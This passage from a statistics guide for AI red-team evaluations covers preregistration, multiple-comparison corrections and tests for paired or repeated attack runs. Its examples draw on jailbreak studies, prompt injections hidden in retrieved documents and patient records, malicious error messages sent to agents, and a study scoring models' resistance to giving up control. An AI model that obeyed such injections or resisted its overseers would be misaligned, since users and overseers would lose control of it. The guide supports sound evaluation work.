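A team can also bias a comparison before calculating anything, by searching for attacks on one model and reusing only the successful ones. Suppose it tries 100 attacks on the undefended model, each with a 30% chance of success, and then runs the 30 that work on the defended model. If the defence does nothing, about 9 will succeed there. Comparing 30 out of 30 with 9 out of 30 gives a p-value far below 0.001, but the undefended model's attack success rate is 100% only because the team discarded the failures. Rerunning the same 30 attacks on both models would give about 9 successes on each.

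A recent study of randomness in jailbreak tests seems at first to show this effect. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models and reported that the ASR can drop by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to succeed more than once. (Their detailed results give 12 to 24 points for this comparison.) The standard search accepts a prompt as soon as the judge, a language model, labels one response harmful. Some accepted prompts must have succeeded by chance, so one would expect them to do worse when the judge scores them again.

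But selection explains only part of the drop. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labelled it harmful all ten times, so repeating the judgement could only lower the ASR. If the judge labels a response harmful 96% of the time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, even without selection. For PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts for another, the ASR was 96% with one new verdict and 80% with ten. The ASR was at most 100% when the search ended, so lucky selection explains at most 4 points of the drop, and the ten-verdict rule explains the 16 points from 96% to 80%. The drop also disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero.

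A different comparison shows the effect of selection more clearly. ASR under the ten-verdict rule was 12 to 30 points higher when the search required ten harmful verdicts in a row to accept a prompt than when it required only one. The lenient search had evidently let in borderline cases that the judge later rejected. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because Monteuuis and colleagues attribute some of the variation between repeated searches to an evaluation set of only 10 prompts, while their appendix mentions 1,000. The practical lesson for a red team is to score the attacks again on both models after the search and leave the search results out of the comparison.

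### Isn't red teaming exploratory?

Red teams look for failures that nobody predicted, so they need to be able to change their approach when something looks promising. Fixing every prompt in advance would make them worse at this. Much of their work doesn't need a p-value. If one prompt gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the team has proved that the model can fail, however it found the prompt. The team needs a test only when it claims that one condition is more vulnerable than another.

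For such claims, the team can explore freely and then confirm the result on fresh runs. It might try ten defences, several judges and every subgroup of attacks, pick the most promising comparison, write down exactly how it will test that comparison, and then collect new data. If the chosen defence does nothing, Fisher's test on the new runs has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however long the search was. This holds only if the team leaves the exploratory runs out of the final count. Simmons and colleagues similarly advise researchers to report exploratory work as exploratory, or to follow it with an exact replication of the design and analysis that worked.

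Exploring first leaves fewer runs for the final test. If a team has 40 runs per condition and uses half of them for exploration, its power to detect a drop in attack success rate from 30% to 5% falls from nearly 80% to about 45%. This loss is serious when human experts carry out the attacks, and such a team may prefer to choose one comparison from the start. For automated attacks, new runs are often cheap enough that the team can add more.

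Vaccaro cites an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that low costs make an undisclosed search easier, so a commitment matters more. Both arguments have merit, since low costs also let sceptics rerun the experiment themselves. But rerunning published code reproduces only the version the team chose to publish, and does not reveal the prompts and judges it tried and abandoned.

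A dishonest team can also search first, then register the version that worked and present it as a prediction. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose their pilot tests in the registration. If the team collects new data after registering, the earlier search doesn't raise the error rate. But reusing the old runs does, and so does registering several confirmations and publishing only the one that succeeded. Registration can't stop a team from lying about either practice, but it leaves a dated record that others can compare with the report.

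Registration also can't fix a poor hypothesis. If a team registers a judge that mistakes refusals for successes, or attacks too weak to threaten either model, it will get a precisely controlled answer to the wrong question. One registered comparison also doesn't show that a defence works with other prompts or models. Gelman writes in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* that a single pre-registered comparison isn't his preferred solution. A team that wants a broader conclusion can commit in advance to a set of models and prompts and report every result. These are good reasons to think harder about the hypothesis, but they don't justify choosing the test after seeing the data.

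A Bayesian analysis doesn't avoid the problem either. Simmons and colleagues argue that it gives researchers even more freedom, because they can also choose the prior.

### Does registration reduce false positives in practice?

Following a plan exactly limits a team's error rate if the test's assumptions hold. The evidence that registration makes researchers follow their plans is much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. If registration prevented p-hacking, the registered studies should have had fewer positive results, but the average share of positive results was 69% in the registered studies and 68% in the others. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that registered studies report more null results, but the paper did not find that.

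Three earlier comparisons did find lower percentages of positive results among preregistered studies (64% against 79%, 44% against 96%, and 48% against 66%). But all three included registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. This also prevents journals from rejecting studies for negative findings, so the lower percentages may be due more to publication decisions than to less p-hacking. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports for that reason.

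Their comparison also has limits. They counted one result per hypothesis in the registered studies but nearly every test result in the others, which could have hidden a difference. Researchers also choose whether to register, and those who do may already be more careful. The registered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 participants, against 116) and more often reported a power analysis (55%, against 23%). This suggests that writing a plan may improve a study's design even if it doesn't prevent p-hacking.

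Researchers often depart from their plans, which is one likely reason for the disappointing results. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 registrations with the published papers and found inconsistencies in six important parts of the studies, including the statistical model and the criteria for drawing conclusions. A related analysis by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found inconsistencies mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. A red team could depart from its plan in the same areas by adding runs, changing the test or dropping failures.

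Other plans are too vague to constrain anyone. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Many registered trials had no analysis plan or one with too little detail, and registration by itself made no meaningful difference to the results. In the working-paper version, they found significantly less p-hacking in registered studies with a complete analysis plan. This doesn't prove that the plans were responsible, because more careful researchers may write more complete plans. None of these studies looked at red teaming, but based on them, a team has little reason to expect much from a registration that contains only "we will compare attack success rates".

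## What should the plan fix in advance?

A plan is specific enough if two analysts could independently apply it to the same raw responses and get the same p-value. "We will compare attack success rates" is too vague because it leaves open which model, attacks, judge and comparison to use.

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments on AI agents. She designed it for behavioural studies, but most of it suits red teaming. Researchers record the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the judge, the rule for refusals, the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision threshold. They also disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

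### What goes wrong without each entry

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore asks for the date of access and a full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4. For an open-weight model, she asks for the hash of the file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and any compression. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether wrapping a model in extra steps or helper agents changes its safety scores, had a mix-up of this kind. Of the 62,808 responses collected, 2,000 that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras excluded them, and the written protocol shows that their scores were not the reason.

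The plan should contain the attacks themselves, the condition each one is assigned to, and the number of tries. If people carry out the attacks, it should also state how long they have and what they know about the defence.

The plan should specify the judge's version, its instructions and a rule for disagreements. Gringras calculated that a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), which tested whether warning labels on messages from other agents protect an AI agent from malicious instructions, has a workable rule for disagreements. An AI judge scored each of 1,200 attack runs twice, and people decided the 91 runs on which the two verdicts differed. Han also scored agents by what they did if they announced a refusal but carried out the instruction anyway, a case that is easy to forget.

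The way missing responses are counted can reverse a result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much important medical information models leave out, on a scale from 0 to 4, when a question comes from a patient and when it comes from a doctor. GPT-5.2 returned 18 empty responses in the main analysis, 17 of them to doctors. If these count as the worst possible omission, the model's omission score is 0.52 points higher for doctors, but if they are excluded, it is 0.41 points higher for patients. The registration had already excluded empty responses, so nobody could choose the rule that gave the preferred answer. A red team must also decide how to count missing responses, because an empty response may mean that the defence blocked the attack, whereas a server error has nothing to do with the defence.

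Defining the unit of analysis is just as important. The plan has to specify whether repeated tries of a prompt count as one run or several. Suppose the team runs every prompt twice, gets the same result both times and counts both. The running example becomes 12 of 40 against 2 of 40, and the p-value falls from 0.091 to 0.006 although the team has tried no new attacks.

The plan should also say that the test is two-sided and name the version, Fisher-Irwin or central, because "Fisher's exact test" alone specifies neither. The two versions give the same p-value when both groups have the same number of runs, but losing a single run can make the p-values differ.

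The plan also needs a single decision rule. *IatroBench* registered two criteria for its six scenarios in which caution is the right answer: an average omission score of at most 1, and a confidence interval with an upper limit of at most 1.5. The models missed the first with an average of 1.15 and met the second with an upper limit of 1.37.

Finally, the plan should list the comparisons the team won't test. Han calculated that with 20 runs per group, the test could detect only differences of about 43 percentage points or more, and treated results from single groups of 20 as descriptive.

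### A plan for the running example

Before its first attack, the team could have written this:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Model | Full version identifier, system prompt, temperature and output limit, all in an attached file |
| Attacks | 40 attached prompts; a random-number generator with a stated seed assigns 20 to each condition |
| Unit of analysis | One prompt, run once in a new conversation |
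| Success | The response gives usable instructions for the forbidden task, according to the attached judge prompt and judge version |
| Disagreement | The judge scores each response twice; if the verdicts differ, a person who doesn't know the condition decides |
| Refusals and errors | Refusals and empty responses count as failures; after a server error, the team runs the same prompt again |
| Primary comparison | ASR with the defence against ASR without it; all other comparisons are exploratory |
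| Test | Two-sided Fisher's exact test, Fisher-Irwin version, significance level 0.05 |
| Stopping rule | 20 runs per condition, with no test before the last one |
| Decision | If p ≤ 0.05, the team reports which condition has the higher success probability; otherwise it draws no conclusion about direction |
| Pilots | Number of prompts, judges and defences the team tried beforehand; none of those runs enter the table |

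Random assignment is the best justification for using Fisher's test here, and the runs aren't paired because each prompt appears in only one condition. The main weakness is the small number of runs, which gives the team only about a 45% chance of detecting a drop in attack success rate from 30% to 5%. The plan should state this too.

The entry for pilots shows how much the team searched first. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen versions of a prompt as misconduct, since developing prompts is a normal part of designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it.

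A team that can't decide between two reasonable judges can commit to reporting both and say in advance how it will combine them. Gringras's scaffolding study took this approach to three analytic choices, which gave 18 combinations. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, had a significant effect in all 18, which is more convincing than a significant result from one well-chosen analysis.

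### Private plan or public registration?

A team can freeze its plan privately by saving the file before the first run and not changing it. If the team follows the plan, this limits its error rate as well as a public registration would. But readers have to trust the team about the plan's date and contents, which they could check with a public registration.

A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) lets readers check both. Readers still can't verify whether the team had already collected data, so Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't.

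Gringras used both methods in the scaffolding study. He registered the main experiment, with 60,112 analysed responses, on OSF. Its results suggested that question format might explain the map-reduce effect, so he designed a follow-up with 4,400 responses. He froze that design before collecting the data but didn't register it. He calls the follow-up exploratory throughout, which seems right because its hypothesis came from the first results.

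Han's methods section states the test, the correction and which groups are too small to test, so readers can check that the results follow those rules. But a methods section alone can't show when Han chose them.

A public plan could contain working attacks, so a red team may have good reason to keep its plan secret. It can publish only the plan's hash. Changing one character of the file would change the hash, so when the team later releases the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original. If the prompts are too dangerous to release at all, an independent auditor can make the same check.

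Software can also enforce a plan. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as whether it writes longer recipes in French than in English. For each hypothesis, the agent picks a test from a list of five, including Fisher's, before it sends the first query. The program stores that choice and applies it in every later round. The agent can still pick an unsuitable test, but it can't switch tests after seeing the results.

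### Correcting for several comparisons

The plan should list the tests that form a family and specify how the team will correct for their number. For example, a team might test three defences and get p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041. Each is below 0.05, but if all three defences are useless, testing each at that threshold gives up to a 15% chance of at least one false positive.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive in the family to 5%. It works through the p-values from smallest to largest:

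1. Compare the smallest, 0.012, with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It is below the cut-off, so the first defence passes.
2. Compare the next, 0.030, with 0.05/2 = 0.025. It is above the cut-off, so the second defence fails and the procedure stops.
3. All remaining defences fail too. The third has a p-value of 0.041, which would have been below its cut-off of 0.05/1, but the procedure never gets that far.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose two of the three defences are useless. Both stay on the list until the first false positive, so the cut-off up to that point is at most 0.05/2. The chance that either gets a p-value that small is at most 2 × 0.025, or 5%. The same argument works for one useless defence or three.

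The Bonferroni correction would use a threshold of 0.0167 for all three tests. Every defence that passes under Bonferroni also passes under Holm, and sometimes others do too. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.041, one defence passes under Bonferroni and all three pass under Holm.

Researchers often report corrected p-values instead of changing the cut-off. For three tests, they multiply the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raise any result that is smaller than the one before it to match. The team's corrected p-values are 0.036, 0.060 and 0.060. In the scaffolding study, two of the three raw p-values were 0.009 and 0.010, and both became 0.017 because the first roughly doubled and the second was raised to match it.

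The correction can change a conclusion. *IatroBench* tested whether five models withhold more from patients than from doctors. Gemini 3 Pro had the fourth-smallest raw p-value, 0.032, which the correction doubles to 0.064, so its result is no longer significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results (counted as zero if there are none). It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 × 1/m, the next smallest with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its cut-off and rejects the null hypothesis for that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

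| p-value | Holm cut-off | Passes Holm? | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.0167 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | No | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 0.041 | Not reached | No | 0.05 | Yes |

All three defences pass with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but only one passes with Holm's correction. If the company will install whatever passes, Holm's correction is the better choice because each false positive means installing a useless defence. If the team is screening a hundred defences for a second experiment, it can use Benjamini-Hochberg and accept that about one in twenty of those that pass may be useless. Han used Benjamini-Hochberg for a family of six comparisons testing whether attackers benefit from forging a message's origin. Holm's correction would have supported a stronger claim about any one of the six.

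The guarantee of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also depends on how the tests are related, and tests that share undefended runs aren't independent. Madras and colleagues use a variant called eBH, whose guarantee holds however the tests are related. When AI agents decided which patterns they had found without a statistical test, an estimated 40% to 95% of their discoveries were false. Testing the proposed patterns on new queries and applying eBH lowered that rate to around the 10% target, but also discarded an average of 36% of the true discoveries.

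### Comparisons that could never be significant

The plan should also include Tarone's method, which leaves out comparisons that can't reach significance. The team finds the smallest whole number k for which at most k comparisons have a smallest possible p-value at or below 0.05/k, then uses 0.05/k as the cut-off for those comparisons. In the earlier example with ten defences, k can't be 3 because four comparisons could meet the cut-off of 0.0167. The same four could meet the cut-off of 0.0125 for k = 4, so k is 4.

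The team has to write down the rule for dropping comparisons in advance and calculate k, the total number of successes in each comparison, before it looks at how those successes split between conditions. The rule uses only k, which determines the smallest possible p-value without revealing which condition had more successes. Fisher's test limits the error rate for every value of k, so dropping comparisons this way isn't p-hacking, though it may look like it because it happens after seeing data.

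Boschloo's test can't use this shortcut, because its smallest possible p-value depends only on the numbers of runs.

### Looking at the results early

A team can test its results early and still keep the false positive rate to at most 5% if the plan schedules each test and divides the 5% between them. Suppose the team plans 40 runs per condition. It could test after 20 and stop if p ≤ 0.01, and otherwise test all the data after 40 with a cut-off of 0.04. The chance of a false positive is at most 1% at the first test and 4% at the second, so it is at most 5% overall.

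With 6 successes against 1 at the first look, the team would continue. If the second half went the same way, the final result would be 12 of 40 against 2 of 40, with a p-value of 0.006. If the true rates are 30% and 5%, the team has about a 19% chance of stopping halfway, and the early look reduces power by at most about 4 percentage points. Clinical trials use more refined versions, called group-sequential designs, which account for the second test's reuse of the first test's data and so allow slightly higher cut-offs.

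The team can also plan to stop early, for example if the defended model has at least as many successful attacks against it as the undefended one after 20 runs each. This can't produce a false positive, because the team stops without rejecting the null hypothesis. It loses a little power, since the defence might have done better in the second half of the runs.

Other planned changes can depend on a pilot. Vaccaro gives the example of lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%. A red team could similarly plan to switch to a stronger set of attacks if fewer than 10% of the first set succeed on the undefended model in the pilot.

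If the team doesn't know how many looks it will need, it can use e-values, as Madras and colleagues do. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. One way to convert a p-value is

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where the team chooses κ, between 0 and 1, in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 1/(2√p). The team calculates an e-value for each new batch of runs and multiplies them together. If the defence does nothing, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team looks. Three batches with a p-value of 0.030 each give 2.89³, or about 24, which is enough.

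This freedom requires many more runs when counts are small. A batch with 6 successes in 20 against 1 in 20 has an e-value of 1.65, so the team would need six such batches, or 120 runs per condition, to reach an e-value of 20. The two-look plan would have finished after 40 per condition. E-values make more sense for an automated search that may run for an unknown number of rounds than for a human red team with a fixed budget.

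### Departing from the plan

A team may have to change its plan, for example because a provider withdraws a model or someone finds a bug in the judge. Vaccaro accepts deviations if the researchers disclose and justify them. A useful disclosure includes the original plan, the change, the reason for it, and whether the team had seen any outcomes when it decided. It should also include the result of the planned analysis if the team can still calculate it.

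Gringras's scaffolding study includes a table comparing nine registered elements with what was actually done. Four were unchanged. The deviations include a sixth model added before the unblinding, a different statistical model, and a configuration error that limited every set-up to 1,024 output tokens when some should have had 2,048. Gringras also couldn't set the temperature of GPT-5.2, so he repeated the main analysis without it. The drop in safety scores under map-reduce was almost unchanged (7.4 percentage points instead of 7.3), but the much smaller effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. Reporting both analyses lets readers see which conclusions depend on including GPT-5.2.

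The same study's registration had a more basic error. Its 500 questions meant to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, actually tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered a new set in an addendum and kept the old one as a comparison unrelated to safety. In another part of the study, the registered protocol called for new questions, but the ones he used also appeared in the main experiment. He didn't run the registered tests on them and presents those results as descriptive.

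The deviation in *IatroBench* is harder to accept. Its registration ruled out using pilot data in the main analyses, but 540 of the 785 scores behind most of its results came from a pilot. Pilots also helped decide which scenarios to keep, so these scores may be higher than new runs would have given. Gringras discloses the reuse and, for one hypothesis, also reports the registered analysis, which averages by scenario and leaves out empty responses. In that analysis, five of the six models pass instead of all six, and GPT-5.2 has a p-value of 0.08.

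If a team tries another test after an unwelcome result, it can report the second p-value as exploratory, but the p-value from the planned test remains the experiment's result.

Suppose instead that the provider withdraws the model after 15 of the 20 defended runs, before anyone has scored a response. The team could write: "We planned 20 runs per condition but completed only 15 with the defence, because the provider withdrew the model. We had not seen any outcomes. Attacks succeeded in 6 of 20 runs without the defence and 1 of 15 with it (p = 0.20). If all five missing attacks had failed, the p-value would have been 0.091, and any successes would have made it larger." So the planned test would not have been significant with any outcome of the missing runs.

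## What if the same attacks are run under both conditions?

Fisher's test treats the 40 attack runs as independent: once the success probability in each condition is known, knowing the outcome of one run doesn't help predict another. Two common designs break this assumption. If a team tries the same attacks with and without the defence but analyses them as unrelated, the p-value is usually too large, so the team misses real effects. Running each attack several times and counting every run as independent can make the p-value far too small, which leads to false positives. The plan for the running example avoids both problems because it runs each of 40 different prompts once, in one condition.

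### Only the changed outcomes count

Suppose the team instead writes 20 attacks and runs each one once without the defence and once with it. Again, 6 attacks succeed without the defence and 1 succeeds with it. The team now also knows whether the attack that succeeded against the defence had worked without it. If it had, 5 attacks stopped working with the defence on and none started working. If it hadn't, 6 stopped working and 1 started working.

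McNemar's test uses only these changed outcomes. Say that an attack has success probability θ and the defence makes no difference to it. The probability that it succeeds only without the defence is θ(1 − θ), and the probability that it succeeds only with the defence is (1 − θ)θ. These are equal, so each changed outcome is like the toss of a fair coin. As in Fisher's test, the unknown θ drops out, but here every attack can have its own θ. If b attacks stop working and c attacks start working, the exact two-sided p-value is

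p = min(1, 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)))

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses. For 5 and 0, this is 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625. For 6 and 1, it is 2 × 8/128 = 0.125. Fisher's test gives 0.091 in both cases, because it ignores which attacks succeeded.

| Successes without and with the defence (20 attacks) | Stopped working | Started working | McNemar | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1, with the 1 among the 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.091 |
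| 6 and 1, with the 1 not among the 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| 12 and 6, with all 6 among the 12 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| 12 and 6, with none of the 6 among the 12 | 12 | 6 | 0.238 | 0.111 |

McNemar's test can't reach the 0.05 level when fewer than six attacks change outcome, so the paired version of the running example can't be significant. Pairing helps more when some attacks succeed in both conditions, as in the third row. Fisher's test treats those attacks as random variation, although they raise both rates equally. Pairing also halves the number of attacks needed for the same number of runs, which matters if experts have to write them.

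Researchers often ignore the pairing when they run the same attacks under both conditions. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, fine-tuned one model on principles for a "virtuous" agent and another on principles for a "subordinate" one, then gave both the same 240 harmful requests. They compared the results with chi-squared and Fisher's tests, which treat the two sets of responses as independent. Of the 52 requests about cybercrime, the virtuous model gave a harmful response to 1 and the subordinate model to 10 (Fisher's p = 0.011). McNemar's test would give p = 0.004 if the subordinate model also gave a harmful response to that 1 request, and p = 0.012 if it did not. Of the 53 requests about illegal activities, the models gave harmful responses to 0 and 5, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.057 and McNemar's gives p = 0.0625. In both categories, the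 two tests lead to the same conclusion at the 0.05 level.

The choice matters even less in very large experiments. *Workerville* (2026), which compares AI agents on the same tasks under different organisational conditions, uses exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction. One of its comparisons has 1,026 pairs and rates of 4.3% and 51.1%, a gap that any reasonable test would detect.

### How much is a repeated run worth?

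Repeating prompts causes worse errors. Suppose the team writes eight prompts, randomly assigns four to each condition and runs each prompt five times. One prompt always works, the other seven never do, and the defence has no effect. The result is always 5 successes in 20 runs in one condition and none in 20 in the other, so Fisher's p-value is 0.047. The team gets a false positive every time, because all five successes come from one prompt.

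The size of the problem depends on ρ, the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts are equally good and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. If v is the variance of a single run, the total number of successes in m runs of one prompt has the variance

m × v + m(m − 1) × ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

because there are m runs and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different runs. With independent runs, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish's work from 1965. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would estimate the ASR equally well.

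For 4 prompts with 5 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 runs are equivalent to about 7 independent runs. More repeats add little, since even an unlimited number of runs of these 4 prompts would be equivalent to only 4/0.5 = 8 independent runs. The team needs 72 runs per condition to detect a drop from 30% to 10%, but 18 runs of each of 4 prompts would be equivalent to only about 8 independent runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan sample sizes by the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses.

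*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations higher than 0.5, between 0.59 and 0.95, for models that solved the same coding problems repeatedly. At those values, the team's 20 runs would provide only as much information as 4 to 6 independent runs. Attacks may differ from coding problems, so a team should estimate the correlation from its own pilot.

Even a small correlation matters if there are many repeats. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1, 25 runs per prompt give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of runs. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.171 in its data. Its 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts and were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, so its reported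 standard errors were about 2.3 times too small.

That correction applies to a single rate, or to a comparison with different prompts in each condition. When both conditions use the same prompts, differences in difficulty affect both equally, and what matters is how much the defence's effect varies from prompt to prompt. *The Granularity Gap* used the same prompts for every model, so it also compared three generations of Gemini with a paired test that treats each prompt as one unit. The differences between generations remained highly significant.

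Repeated verdicts by a judge have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models as judges doesn't make the verdicts independent either. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, the verdicts of five models were worth about 1.6 independent verdicts.

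### Testing prompts instead of runs

The design effect shows how serious the problem is, but it can't be used to correct Fisher's test, because a 2×2 table needs whole-number counts and the team would have 2 successes in 6.67 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls the use of effective sample sizes in such formulas a rough heuristic. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution.

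A simpler solution is to calculate one success rate per prompt and compare those rates with a permutation test. If the team randomly assigned eight prompts to the conditions and the defence does nothing, each of the 70 ways to split the prompts into two groups of four was equally likely. The p-value is the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. It depends heavily on how the successes are spread over the prompts:

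| Successes per prompt without defence | Successes per prompt with defence | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.086 |
| 5, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 |

Both rows add up to 6 successes in 20 against 1 in 20, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.091. The permutation test gives a similar p-value when the successes are spread evenly across prompts, but there is hardly any evidence that the defence had an effect when five of the seven successes come from one prompt.

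If the same four prompts appear in both conditions, the answer also depends on the claim. Suppose the counts in the second row come from the same four prompts, in the same order. The defence then reduces the first prompt's successes from 5 to 1 and the second's from 1 to 0, and leaves the other two at 0. The team can test two different claims:

- **The defence makes a difference for these four prompts.** If it doesn't, the ten runs of each prompt are interchangeable. Shuffling them between conditions, separately for each prompt, gives a p-value of 0.024.
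- **The defence makes a difference for prompts of this kind.** The prompts are now the sample. A sign-flip test assumes that, if the defence has no effect overall, each prompt's change was equally likely to be an increase or a decrease. It tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as large as observed. Only two prompts changed, so the p-value is 0.5.

With four prompts, a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125, no matter how many times the team runs each prompt. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six prompts, so 20 prompts with one run each are far more useful for the second claim than four prompts with five runs each.

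*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) uses this method on a larger scale. It averages the repeated runs of each item, compares the averages across conditions and tests the differences with 20,000 random sign flips. It computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole items, along with all their runs.

Del Pinal and colleagues do something similar in a test of whether models resist giving up power. A simulated user presses the model to give up something, such as control over a process, and a judge scores its resistance from 1 to 10. The researchers average the repeated conversations for each of 50 scenarios and compare the models scenario by scenario with a paired t-test. The virtuous model scored 5.95 on average and the subordinate model 3.85 (p < 0.001). They treat the results for individual categories as only indicative, because each has ten scenarios.

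Mixed models can handle more complicated designs, such as unequal numbers of repeats or several target models. For attack success, a typical version is

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × defence + uᵢ + vᵢ × defence

where "defence" is 1 if the defence is on and 0 otherwise. The term uᵢ lets prompt i be easier or harder than average, and vᵢ lets the defence work better or worse on it. The average effect of the defence is β₁. Leaving out vᵢ amounts to assuming that the defence changes the log odds equally for every prompt, which can make the result look too certain.

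*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses mixed models to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from random variation between responses. It likens taking one response per prompt to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, in which researchers ignore that their materials are only a sample. For small red-team experiments, though, a permutation test is usually safer. Four prompts are too few to estimate how much prompts vary, and if no attack beats the defence, the estimate of β₁ is infinite.

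### When both problems occur together

Many agent evaluations use the same attacks in both conditions and repeat each attack. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) redesigned an application that writes medical reports, replacing one agent that had access to everything with several that each had limited access. He tested both versions with 20 attacks hidden in retrieved documents and 20 hidden in the free-text fields of patient records. Each attack ran once on each of five language models, which gave 100 pairs of runs for each type of attack.

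For the free-text attacks, the ASR fell from 42% to 25%. Fisher's test, which Kearns didn't use, would give a p-value of about 0.02. McNemar's test gives 0.0009, because 21 of the 100 attack-model pairs went from success to failure and only 4 went from failure to success. However, those pairs contain only 20 different attacks, each run on five models, so Kearns also counted how many models each attack worked on. After the redesign, ten attacks worked on fewer models, two worked on more, and eight worked on the same number. A sign test, which treats each changed attack as a coin toss, gives 0.039. Accounting for the pairing greatly lowered the p-value, but also accounting for the repeated attacks raised it above the value from Fisher's test.

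The success rate of attacks in retrieved documents also fell, from 31% to 10%. Thirteen of these attacks succeeded against fewer models after the redesign, and one succeeded against more (p = 0.002). The stricter test still supports the conclusion that the redesign helped against both types of attack.

A second, less robust example comes from *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026), which studied what agents do when an action such as sending an invoice times out and they don't know whether it went through. The agent then gets an error message that is either neutral or malicious. In Retinraj's own runs, no malicious message made a model take an unauthorised action. But when the invoice had not been sent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was less likely to finish the job after a malicious message than after a neutral one.

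Retinraj ran 24 tasks three times with each kind of message, which gave 72 pairs. With the original instructions, Luna finished correctly in 9 of 72 runs after neutral messages and 1 of 72 after malicious ones. A second version of the instructions explained that sending "exactly one" invoice referred to the final result and not to the number of attempts. With it, Luna finished in 70 and 62 runs. The difference is 8 runs both times, but the p-values depend on the unit:

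| Test | Original instructions | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, ignoring the pairs | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| McNemar, 72 pairs | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| Sign flips, 24 tasks | 0.031 | 0.117 |
| Sign flips, 8 templates | 0.063 | 0.375 |

The last row is included because the 24 tasks came from only eight templates, which Retinraj reused for invoices, support tickets and payments. With either set of instructions, messages asking the agent to undo the original action account for five of the eight missing completions. The data therefore suggest that a few templates disrupt Luna, but are weak evidence about malicious error messages in general. Retinraj is similarly cautious and calls the calculations sensitivity checks, partly because he chose the outcome after collecting the data and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

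### Is p = 0.03 or p = 0.06 the right result?

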